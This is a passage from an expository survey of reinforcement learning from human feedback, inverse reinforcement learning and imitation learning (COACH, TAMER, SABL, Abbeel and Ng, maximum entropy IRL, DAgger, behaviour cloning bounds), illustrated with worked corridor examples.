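The probabilities in a state always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0. Subtracting the same number from every action's Q-value therefore leaves the average update unchanged. Subtracting V^π(s) turns the Q-value into the advantage, and COACH puts the person's feedback f in its place:

Δθ = α · [∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)] · f

If the feedback f equals the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, where no small change would improve it. A trainer would have to see the agent's action probabilities to give exactly that feedback, but in practice people estimate them by watching the agent. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* classes COACH as guidance rather than a replacement reward because the feedback acts on the gradient.

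Suppose that in one cell of the corridor, forward has a Q-value of 1 and back has a Q-value of 0. If the agent goes forward with probability p, the value of the cell is p, so the advantage of forward is 1 − p and the advantage of back is −p.

| Probability of forward | Advantage of forward | Advantage of back | Probability of forward after one "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.55 |
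| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.92 |

(The last column assumes that "good" counts as +1, that α = 1, and that the policy is a softmax, which turns a score for each action into probabilities.)

A trainer whose feedback follows the advantage praises good actions less as the agent improves, but punishes mistakes heavily once the agent is an expert. Behaviour analysts give animal trainers similar advice. They also recommend rewarding a mediocre action while it is an improvement and punishing it later. MacGlashan and colleagues show that feedback based on the advantage changes in this way too. If three actions have Q-values of 0, 1 and 2, the middle one has an advantage of about +1 for an agent that nearly always picks the worst action, and about −1 for an agent that nearly always picks the best.

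The derivation also suggests that COACH should work with trainers who prefer praise to punishment. Giving +1 for forward and 0 for back produces the same average update as giving +0.5 and −0.5, because the two sets of feedback differ by a constant. But the individual updates differ, so learning may be less steady.

### When a small reward does harm

Praise can make a TAMER agent less likely to repeat the action that earned it. Suppose an agent predicts a signal of 3 for staying still and 2.5 for moving. It stays, and the trainer gives a single press worth +1. With α = 0.5, the prediction for staying falls to 3 + 0.5 × (1 − 3) = 2, so the agent moves next time. The trainer meant to approve, but the press lowered the prediction for staying because +1 is less than the predicted 3.

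MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They wanted it to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and to drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. They first used many rapid rewards, which added up to a large signal, to teach it to stay still, and then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove off. With COACH, any positive signal makes the action more likely and giving no feedback changes nothing, so a trainer can safely praise less as the robot improves.

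On the robot, COACH also had to allow for delay in the trainer's feedback, because the robot chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. The algorithm applies each signal to the action taken six steps, or about 0.2 seconds, earlier. It also keeps an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent actions, so that one signal can reinforce several of them. The trainer used a game controller to give +1, −1 or +4. For the +1 and −1 signals, the trace loses half its strength in about half a second. For +4, losing half takes nearly four minutes, which is long enough to reward a whole sequence of actions.

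The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, including the time to check that it worked. For one, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then gave feedback of +4. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at this one and at going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. The only trainer was one of COACH's inventors, and the comparison has no numerical scores, so it mainly shows what an expert can do with the method.

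### Three algorithms, three kinds of feedback

The conference version of the COACH paper adds a simulated test in which the researchers controlled the feedback. The agent had to get from one corner of an 8-by-5 grid to an adjacent corner without entering the six cells directly between them. "Task" feedback was +5 at the goal, −1 in a forbidden cell and 0 elsewhere. "Action" feedback added +1 for each action that matched the best policy. "Improvement" feedback was the exact advantage under the learner's current policy. The researchers ran each combination 99 times.

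| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Learns well | Can fail to learn | Poor without a trace, reasonable with one |
| Action | Fails because of positive circuits | Best by a small margin | Learns well |
| Improvement | Mostly poor, and 14% of runs still fail after 100 episodes | Very poor at first, and 29% of runs never improve | Best |

Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was built for. Only COACH worked with all three kinds, though with task feedback it needed an eligibility trace and was still slower than Q-learning. TAMER's result is harder to interpret because its update in this test added α · f to the prediction without subtracting the old prediction, so the agent kept a running total of feedback. The original algorithm might have failed less often or in a different way. The last row shows COACH under ideal conditions, since real trainers can't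 calculate an exact advantage.

### What silence means

TAMER and COACH learn nothing when the trainer gives no feedback, but that silence can be informative. Many dog trainers give a treat for a correct action and nothing for a wrong one, so the dog can infer from a missing treat that it made a mistake. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) introduced SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), an algorithm that can also learn from missing feedback.

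SABL assumes that the trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. The trainer stays silent with probability μ⁺ after an action that seems right, and with probability μ⁻ after one that seems wrong. The probability of silence is then

- (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ after a right action
- εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ after a wrong action

With ε = 0.2 and a trainer who gives praise but rarely punishes (μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9), silence has a probability of 0.26 after a right action and 0.74 after a wrong one. If the corridor agent starts with no idea which way to go and its first step forward is met with silence, its estimate of the chance that forward is right falls from 50% to 26%. With a trainer who nearly always responds (μ⁺ = μ⁻ = 0.1), silence is equally likely after a right or wrong action, so the estimate stays at 50%.

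In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) classified 227 training sessions by the trainer's strategy. In 125 of them, the trainer usually rewarded correct actions and usually ignored wrong ones. In 93, the trainer usually responded to both. Six sessions relied mainly on punishment, and in the other three the trainer rarely responded.

The task in these sessions was to teach a cartoon dog to run towards rats approaching a cornfield from 12 points. In the first user study, the dog learned the fully correct behaviour in 53% of sessions with SABL, compared with 17% and 19% for two algorithms that treated feedback as a numerical reward. SABL needs values for μ⁺ and μ⁻ in advance, and both were set to 0.1. In a second study, in which all the trainers came from dog-training forums, SABL's success rate was only 23%, probably because these trainers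 used silence as criticism more often. I-SABL, a version that estimates the trainer's strategy from the feedback so far, had a success rate of 50%.

Each rat was a separate problem, so the dog never had to plan ahead. The dependence of feedback on the current policy may also cause trouble for SABL. A trainer may reward correct actions at first, then stop giving feedback because the agent has learned them. An algorithm that has learned to treat this trainer's silence as criticism would then count it as evidence against those correct actions.

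### Learning from pixels

The early versions of TAMER and COACH used hand-designed features. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the linear model with a neural network and trained agents to play the Atari game Bowling from images. Two screen images contain 51,200 pixel values, far too many to learn about from a few hundred button presses. The researchers therefore first trained part of the network, without human feedback, to compress the images into 100 numbers. They then kept that part fixed, so only a small network had to learn from the trainer's feedback.

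Deep TAMER also stores all feedback and reuses it. Trainers gave a signal about once every 25 time steps, while the network made an extra update from stored feedback every 10. Instead of making one update for a weighted average of recent steps, it fits the signal to each step separately and weights each error by that step's credit:

loss = w · [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²

Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, after a 10-minute practice session. On average, the agents passed their trainers' scores after seven minutes, and by the end six of the nine were better than their trainers. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the images. Two standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithms also failed in the 15 minutes. In earlier work, such algorithms hadn't learned a good policy even after 50 to 100 million steps, probably because the game gives so few rewards.

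Spreading credit evenly over roughly the last four seconds worked better than concentrating it on delays of less than a second, apparently because trainers waited to see how many pins fell, two to four seconds after the throw. They were judging the outcome, although TAMER assumes that trainers look ahead to an action's effects. The method still worked because the outcome came within the four-second window. If an action's effects took minutes to appear, the trainer would have to predict them.

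*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) did the same for COACH. Deep COACH stores short stretches of behaviour, up to 10 steps long, each ending with a signal from the trainer. When it reuses a stretch, it weights each step by how much more or less likely the current policy is to take that action than the earlier policy was. This doesn't fully solve the problem of old feedback, because the trainer was comparing the action with how the agent behaved at the time.

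The algorithm also has a strong entropy bonus, which keeps the action probabilities close to equal. Because the agent always takes the most probable action, a few signals are then enough to change what it does, and the trainer can see that the feedback is working. The theory calls for choosing actions at random according to their probabilities, but Arumugam and colleagues decided this would make the agent's behaviour too hard to interpret.

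In a Minecraft room, an agent trained with Deep COACH learned to walk to a gold block and to patrol the walls clockwise, each in 10 to 15 minutes and with fewer than 100 feedback signals. An agent trained with Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but needed many more signals before its behaviour changed at all. When patrolling, it stopped often, sometimes got stuck turning left and right, and in some trials forgot what it had learned and never recovered. The linear version of COACH did worse than both.

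Two of the paper's authors were the only trainers, and they had tuned the settings. When teaching the agent to reach the block, they mostly punished it at first and needed relatively little praise, whereas most untrained people do the reverse. Arumugam and colleagues left tests with ordinary users to future work.

### Continuous ratings from untrained people

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) recruited 50 trainers with no knowledge of the algorithm. They rated the agent at every step by moving a mouse pointer over a scale instead of pressing keys. *GUIDE* shifted all ratings back in time by a fixed two seconds for a bowling game and one second for two maze games, in which the agent had to find a treasure or catch an opponent.

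GUIDE goes back to treating the rating as a reward, with γ = 0.99. It adds the rating to a hand-written reward function, which in the mazes gives +10 for success and −1 for each step, so the agent has an incentive to finish even if the trainer rates generously. After 10 minutes, the trainer leaves, and a network trained to imitate the trainer's ratings supplies them for another 10 minutes.

In the maze games, agents trained by the 15 people who scored highest on cognitive tests succeeded up to 30% more often than agents that learned from the written reward alone. They beat a version of Deep TAMER adapted for continuous actions by up to 50%, but that comparison favours GUIDE because the adapted Deep TAMER learned from the human ratings alone. In bowling, all the methods did about equally well. Agents trained by people who scored lower on the tests did worse, so the results depended on the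 trainer here too.

A network that imitates the trainer needs consistent ratings. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, reexamined the ratings from these 50 people and found that nearly identical behaviour often received very different ratings at different times. They suggest that trainers at first reward an agent for exploring and later expect it to head for the goal. They therefore compare ratings only within five-second windows, during which a trainer's standards should hardly change, and learn a reward from the comparisons. This fits the advantage view. If two ratings are advantages of different actions in the same state and under the same policy, subtracting one from the other cancels the state's value and leaves the difference in Q-values.

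With the 15 best-scoring trainers, this method improved on GUIDE in all three games. With all 50, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure game because some people's ratings were too unreliable. Ji and Chen then trained a separate reward model for each person and had all 50 models vote on each comparison. This approach gave the best results for both groups, and in the maze games it even beat a detailed reward written by experts.

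### The cost in human time

Live feedback suits tasks that people can teach in minutes and judge as they watch, such as playing simple games and controlling small robots. Researchers are still studying how people give this feedback. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025), for example, examines TAMER and how a robot's appearance relates to trainers' bias towards positive feedback.

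The approach scales poorly because someone has to watch the agent while it learns. Running a hundred copies of an agent speeds up learning from a written reward, but a trainer can follow only one of them. Warnell and colleagues note that Christiano and colleagues' comparison-based method needed about 10 million steps in a simulator. The bowling game runs at 20 steps per second, so a person would need almost six days without a break to watch that many. A method that learns a reward from a small sample of the agent's behaviour can let the agent practise unwatched the rest of the time. TAMER and COACH need far fewer steps, but a person has to watch nearly all of them.

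## Apprenticeship learning: inferring a reward from demonstrations

In apprenticeship learning, the person only has to demonstrate the task. An algorithm infers a reward that would explain what the person did, and the agent then trains on that reward. Researchers call the inference step inverse reinforcement learning because reinforcement learning usually starts with a reward and derives a policy from it.

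### One behaviour, many rewards

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to control theory, where Kalman asked in 1964 whether someone watching an optimal controller could work out the costs it minimises. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* posed the question for MDPs: given an MDP without its reward function and a policy known to be optimal, which reward functions make that policy optimal? According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell wanted the answer for modelling how animals and people learn and for building agents that behave well.

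Suppose the reward depends only on the state. The policy π is then optimal if, in every state s, no other action a leads to better next states than the policy's own action does:

Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · V^π(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V^π(s′)

Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives this condition from the Bellman equation. The current state's reward drops out because it is the same for every action. For a fixed policy, V^π is a weighted sum of the rewards, so the condition is a set of linear inequalities, which many reward functions usually satisfy.

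A person in the corridor always goes forward. The table shows whether each of five rewards meets the condition, with γ = 0.9 and the goal's reward given once, on arrival.

| Reward in cells 1, 2, 3 and the goal | Values when always going forward | Is always going forward optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Yes, and so is every other policy |
| −1, −1, −1, 0 | −2.71, −1.9, −1, 0 | Yes |
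| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.73, 0.81, 0.9, 1 | Yes |
| −1, 0, 0, 0 | −1, 0, 0, 0 | Yes, but hovering between cells 2 and 3 is as good |
| 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.81, 0.9, 1, 0 | No, because going back from cell 3 is better |

The person might want to reach the goal, dislike every step, or dislike only cell 1. Someone whose reward is zero everywhere could also behave this way, since no other behavior would earn more. The demonstration rules out only the last row.

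From the remaining rewards, Ng and Russell chose the one that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin. They also added a penalty on the size of the rewards, which favours rewards that are zero in most states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. Linear programming can solve the resulting problem efficiently. But the designers chose to prefer a wide margin and simple rewards, and the demonstration gives no evidence for either preference.

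### Abbeel and Ng's algorithm

Abbeel and Ng avoided the ambiguity by aiming for a good policy instead of the true reward. They assume that the designer can list the features that matter, such as colliding or being in the right lane, and that only their weights are unknown. Each state s has a vector φ(s) of k features between 0 and 1, and the true reward is w\* · φ(s), where the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. A policy's feature expectations are the discounted totals of the features that it collects:

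μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The policy's expected return is then w\* · μ(π). If two policies have the same feature expectations, they have the same return under every possible set of weights. The algorithm therefore tries to match the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, which it estimates by averaging over the demonstrations:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, with length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, t.
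3. If t is at most a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Solve the MDP with reward w · φ(s), add the optimal policy to the list, and return to step 2.

Step 2 is the same calculation that a support vector machine, a standard classifier, uses to separate two sets of points. A simpler version, the projection method, keeps a point μ̄ that starts at the first policy's feature expectations. After each new policy, it moves μ̄ to the point closest to μ_E on the line through μ̄ and that policy's feature expectations. The new weights are μ_E − μ̄.

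In the corridor example, each cell and the goal has its own feature, which equals 1 when the agent is at that location and 0 otherwise. The expert goes straight through the cells to the goal, so its feature expectations are (1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729). If the algorithm starts with a policy that always goes back, the agent never leaves cell 1 and its feature expectations are (10, 0, 0, 0).

| Round | Weights for cells 1, 2, 3 and the goal | Margin t | Best policy for these weights | Its feature expectations |
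|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 | 9.11 | Hover between cells 2 and 3 | 1, 4.74, 4.26, 0 |
| 2 | −2.43, −2.56, −2.30, 0.73 | 4.28 | Go straight to the goal | 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 |

The first weights reward whatever the expert did more of than the agent in cell 1. The positive weights on cells 2 and 3 then create a positive circuit, as a generous trainer's praise does. In round 2, the algorithm compares the expert with a blend of both earlier policies, which spends too long in all three cells and never reaches the goal. Each cell therefore gets a negative weight, and the agent goes straight to the goal. Its feature expectations now equal the expert's, so the algorithm stops.

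The final weights happen to resemble a cost for every step, but the guarantee doesn't depend on that. If a policy's feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, then for any admissible w\*

|w\* · μ(π) − w\* · μ_E| ≤ ‖w\*‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

so the policy's return under the true reward is within ε of the expert's. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the learned "reward" as a classifier that tells the expert apart from the agent's attempts so far, which is a fair description of step 2.

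When the algorithm stops, at least one policy on its list is nearly as good as the expert, but which one depends on w\*, which is unknown. A person can inspect the policies and choose one, or the agent can pick one at random before each run, with probabilities that bring the average feature expectations close to the expert's.

Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds grows at most in proportion to

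k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k / ((1 − γ)ε))

and that, to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k / δ)

demonstrations. For the corridor's four features, with γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the second formula gives about 4,060 demonstrations. One is enough in practice because this expert and this corridor behave identically every time. The formula has to cover the worst case, in which demonstrations vary a great deal.

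### Gridworlds and driving styles

Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm on grids of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions. About a tenth of the regions carried a reward, and 30% of the agent's moves went in a random direction. The expert followed the optimal policy for the hidden reward. The algorithm came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, while methods that copied the expert's actions needed far more. One of those methods repeated the expert's action in any cell the expert had visited and moved at random elsewhere, so it needed demonstrations that covered most of the grid. The inferred reward applied even to cells the expert had never entered.

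In a second experiment, one of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. The car travelled faster than the other traffic and could change lanes or leave the road. Fifteen features recorded its lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. The researchers ran 30 rounds for each style and chose a policy by inspection.

| Style | Time in collision, person | Time in collision, agent | Learned weight on collisions |
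|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid cars, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.08 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.23 |
| Stay in the middle lane, ignore cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.01 |

The weights distinguish a driver who aims at other cars from one who only fails to avoid them. For the middle-lane driver, the weight on being in that lane was 0.81 and the weight on collisions was almost zero. Other behavior was matched less closely. The driver who hit cars spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, compared with 32% for the agent. There was no true reward to score the agents against, so the only evidence is these figures and the researchers' view that the agents had learned each style.

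### A demonstrator who wastes a step

An agent that matches an expert also matches the expert's mistakes. Suppose the person in the corridor always begins by stepping back, which leaves them in cell 1, and then walks to the goal. If the only two features are being in the corridor and reaching the goal, the demonstrator's feature expectations are (3.44, 0.66), while a direct run has (2.71, 0.73). An agent that goes straight to the goal in 90% of runs and stays in cell 1 forever in the other 10% has exactly the same feature expectations as the demonstrator, so under feature matching, it is a perfect imitation.

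Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, use an extra piece of knowledge to do better. They assume the designer knows whether each feature is good or bad, so that after flipping the signs of the bad ones, every weight is zero or positive, and the weights add up to 1. They then treat learning as a game. The agent chooses a policy, possibly a random mixture, and an opponent chooses the weights that make it look worst compared with the expert:

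v\* = max over policies, min over weights, of [w · μ(π) − w · μ_E]

The value v\* can't be negative, because for any weights the opponent might choose, some policy does at least as well as the expert. It can be positive, as in the corridor example. The direct run spends less time in the corridor and reaches the goal sooner, so it does better than the demonstrator whatever the weights are.

The algorithm starts with equal weights. In each round, it finds the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy compares worst with the expert. At the end, the agent randomly picks one of these policies. With enough rounds and demonstrations, the agent's return is at least the expert's plus v\*, minus ε. The number of rounds grows with ln k instead of k ln k, which saves much computation when there are many features.

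Syed and Schapire compared it with the projection method in a driving simulator, where speed was treated as a good feature and collisions and leaving the road as bad ones.

| Demonstrator | Projection method | Game-theoretic method |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, 1.1 collisions per second | Fast, 1.1 collisions per second | Fast, 0.5 collisions per second |
| Slow, 2.23 collisions and 8 departures from the road per second | Same as the demonstrator | Medium speed, no collisions, never off the road |
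| None | Not applicable | Medium speed, no collisions, never off the road |

With the bad driver, the method produced the same results as with no driver, so the improvement came from the signs of the features. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm treated deliberate crashing as a preference to be learned, while Syed and Schapire's treats it as incompetence. The demonstration alone can't show which interpretation is right. If the designer is unsure of a feature's sign, Syed and Schapire advise including both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature forces v\* to zero, and the agent goes back to imitating the demonstrator.

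### Maximum entropy: a probability for every path

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the goal of matching features but objected that many different mixtures of behaviour can do it. They choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning that it favours no path over another beyond what the matching requires. When actions have predictable results, this gives each path ζ the probability

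P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f_ζ) / Z(θ)

where f_ζ is the path's total for each feature, θ holds the reward weights, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely. The algorithm looks for the weights that give the demonstrations the highest likelihood. The gradient of the average log-likelihood is

∇L = f̃ − Σ over s of D(s) · φ(s)

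Here f̃ is the demonstrator's average total for each feature, and D(s) is the expected number of visits to state s under the model. If the demonstrator takes four steps and the model's expected number is five, the gradient for a "number of steps" feature is −1, so the weight on steps falls. At the optimum, the model's expected feature totals match the demonstrator's.

If the demonstrator always wastes one step and the number of steps is the only feature, the best weight is about −1.23 per step, so each extra step multiplies a path's probability by 0.29. The model gives the direct run a probability of 56% and the demonstrator's four-step path 16%, and spreads the rest over longer paths. Its runs average four steps, like the demonstrator's, without the 10% of runs that never end. An agent that maximises the learned reward, instead of sampling from the model, goes straight to the goal.

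A large task has too many paths to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the possible end states. It adds up the exponentiated rewards of all paths from each state, which gives the probability of each action. It then works forwards from the start to calculate D(s). When actions have random results, the algorithm needs an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced an exact algorithm that learned rewards better than approximate algorithms did.

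Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering over 100,000 miles. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, and 22 features described road types, speeds, lanes and turns. Each model learned from a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their starting points and destinations.

| Model | Average share of the route predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
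|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Best model based on single actions | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum margin planning looks for a reward under which the demonstrated route clearly beats every other route. Such a reward may not exist, because real drivers are inconsistent and the features leave out things they care about. Like maximum entropy, the model based on single actions allows for noise, but it compares choices one junction at a time. If one turn leads to a single route and the other to two, and all three are equally good, it gives them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, while maximum entropy gives each a third. Maximum entropy's improvement over that model is statistically significant but small. Most of its gain over assuming that drivers take the fastest route came from learning their preferences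 at all.

### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Instead of choosing one reward, an algorithm can keep track of how plausible each one is. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a prior probability for every reward function and assume that the expert takes action a in state s with a probability proportional to exp(α · Q\*(s, a)). A larger α means more confidence in the expert's ability to pick the best action. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior:

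P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | R) · P(R)

In the corridor, for example, suppose α = 10, γ = 0.9, and only three rewards are possible, all equally likely at first: zero everywhere, +1 at the goal, and +1 in cell 3. After one direct run to the goal, the goal reward has a probability of 79% and the zero reward 21%. After a second, the probabilities are 93% and 7%. The first run almost rules out the cell 3 reward, because someone with that reward would almost never leave cell 3 for the goal. The zero reward becomes less likely because someone with that reward would choose at random and would probably have turned back at some point. If we assumed that experts never made mistakes, the zero reward would fit the demonstrations perfectly, however many we saw.

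The prior can express what the designer knows, for example that most states have little reward or that neighbouring states tend to have similar rewards. Under one such prior, when the expert's optimal policy is fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward. But the most probable reward may be unrepresentative if several very different rewards are plausible. Ramachandran and Amir instead use the average reward under the posterior, and prove that the best policy for this average also minimises the expected loss from not knowing the true reward. The average is hard to calculate, so they estimate it with a random walk through possible rewards, recomputing the optimal policy only when a step changes it.

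In their tests on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, this method recovered rewards and policies more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm. The "experts" were programs. Some had stopped learning before they were optimal, and others planned only a limited number of steps ahead.

### What the methods assume

All of these methods assume that the demonstrations are at least roughly aimed at the goal. The maximum-entropy and Bayesian versions tolerate mistakes, but they assume that mistakes are rarer the more reward they lose, and a person with a consistent bias can violate that assumption. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the expert isn't exploring and doesn't change policy over time, which excludes someone who is still learning the task.

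The designer has to supply the right features. In Abbeel and Ng's simulator, no feature recorded how close the car came to vehicles in the next lane, so the algorithm couldn't learn a driver's preferences about that distance. If the features can only approximate the true reward, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the approximation error. A set with one feature for every state-action pair can express any reward, but the bound on the number of demonstrations grows with the number of features.

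The algorithm must also solve the MDP, usually many times. Zhang and colleagues call this a major drawback of most inverse methods, although the resulting policies are often more robust than copied ones because the agent practises in the situations that its own actions lead to. Neural versions reduce the computation by updating the reward and the policy together. When the transition probabilities are unknown, Syed and Schapire suggest estimating them from the demonstrations and treating any action the expert rarely took as leading to a dead end. Researchers who taught a helicopter to fly aerobatics learned a model of its dynamics.

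### Which rewards the data can identify

An agent can repeat the same task without knowing the true reward, but it may need the true reward if the task changes. Suppose the corridor agent has learned that the person dislikes cell 1, which fits the demonstration. If the agent now starts in cell 2, it has no reason to go to the goal.

Cao and colleagues worked out exactly what remains unknown, for an expert who is noisy in a particular way. This expert maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of their choices, so they take every action sometimes and better actions more often. Suppose an observer has watched for long enough to know the expert's policy π perfectly, along with γ, λ and the transition probabilities. The observer can then choose any value v(s) for each state, and the reward

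R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′)

will produce exactly the observed policy. No other rewards will. With n states and k actions, there are n × k unknown rewards, but the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n unknowns, one for each state.

In the corridor, raising v for cell 2 by 1 adds 1 to the reward for any action taken in cell 2 and subtracts 0.9 from the reward for any action that leads there. An agent loses 0.9 on entering the cell and gains 1 a step later, which is discounted to 0.9 at the time of entry. The changes cancel, so the agent's behaviour stays the same. This is a form of potential-based reward shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general state and action spaces, where rewards for situations that the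 expert has no chance of reaching also remain unknown.

The changes cancel only at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.5, the agent would lose 0.9 to gain something worth 0.5, so it would avoid cell 2 more often. Cao and colleagues prove that two experts with the same reward but different discount factors, or with the same reward in two different environments, can therefore reveal the reward up to an added constant. This requires the two situations to differ enough that a system of linear equations has essentially one solution. Nobody can set a person's discount factor, so it is more practical to vary the environment, for instance by recording the same driver in different towns.

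This result assumes perfect knowledge of both policies, and if the two situations are nearly alike, small errors in estimating the policies can cause large errors in the reward. An agent also may not need to recover the reward completely. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2022 proof that demonstrations from several environments can be enough for a learned reward to transfer to new environments, even when they don't fully determine the reward. The proof assumes that the environments' transition matrices are linearly independent.

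## Deep imitation learning and its Q-learning form

Apprenticeship learning has to solve the task again for every reward it considers, which is expensive when the policy is a large neural network. Imitation learning uses the same demonstrations but aims for the policy directly. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, is ordinary supervised learning. Each demonstrated step is a training example, with the state as input and the person's action as the correct output, and training usually minimises the log loss:

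loss = −Σ log π(a | s), summed over the demonstrated steps

This needs no reward and no practice in the environment.

### How small errors add up

A cloned policy learns from states the expert visited but has to act in states it reaches itself. Suppose it picks a wrong action 0.1% of the time in familiar states, and that its first mistake takes it somewhere the expert never went, where it gets every later step wrong. A 10-step run then contains 0.055 wrong steps on average and a 100-step run contains 4.9, about 89 times as many. If the policy could return to the expert's path after each mistake, the averages would be 0.01 and 0.1.

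*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from a general version of this result. If each of T steps has a cost between 0 and 1, and the policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε in states the expert visits, the policy's total cost can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε, and some tasks reach this bound.

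Their remedy, DAgger (short for "Dataset Aggregation"), collects the expert's advice about states that the learner visits:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Have the expert name the right action for each of those states.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones, train a new policy on everything, and return to step 2.

With enough rounds, the extra cost of the best policy is at most about uTε, where ε measures disagreement with the expert in the states the learners visited, and u is the most cost that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the corridor, a step back wastes at most two steps, so u is 2 for any corridor length and the extra cost grows at most in proportion to T. If a wrong step could drop the agent through a trapdoor, u could be as large as T, and the guarantee would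 be no better than cloning's.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, whose track floats in space. A person steered with a joystick, and a linear controller learned to steer from a small image of the screen. More laps of expert driving didn't improve the cloned controller, because the laps were nearly all alike and included no recoveries from mistakes. After 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger's controller never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so its demonstrations included no examples of getting unstuck.

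DAgger's drawback is the work it requires of the expert, who has to keep giving the correct steering angle while the learned policy drives the kart.

### When cloning is enough

The quadratic bound made cloning look much worse than it often is in practice. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved a stronger guarantee for cloning with log loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's expected return falls short of the expert's by at most

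8R · log(2|Π| / δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and total reward always lies between 0 and R. The length of the task, H, doesn't appear. If every step can earn up to 1, then R equals H and the shortfall grows in proportion to H instead of H².

The older argument counts the length of a run twice, because a longer run has more chances for a mistake and more steps for a mistake to ruin. Foster and colleagues analyze whole runs instead, and show that minimizing log loss limits the probability of making any mistake during a run. This limit depends on the number of demonstrations and policies, not on the length of the run, so length matters only because a mistake can ruin more steps in a longer run.

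The result has three conditions:

- The learner's set of policies must include the expert's policy.
- The policy must use the same parameters at every step, as most neural networks do. With separate parameters for each step, log |Π| grows with H and the quadratic dependence returns.
- The expert must always take the same action in the same state. For an expert who varies, the error shrinks with √n instead of n, and the number of demonstrations needed can grow with H².

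Without further assumptions about the set of policies, no interactive method, including DAgger, can improve on these rates. Interaction can still help in particular cases, such as when an expert's first move is complicated but any mistake in it is easy to correct. DAgger can then learn the correction, while a cloned policy has to learn the complicated move.

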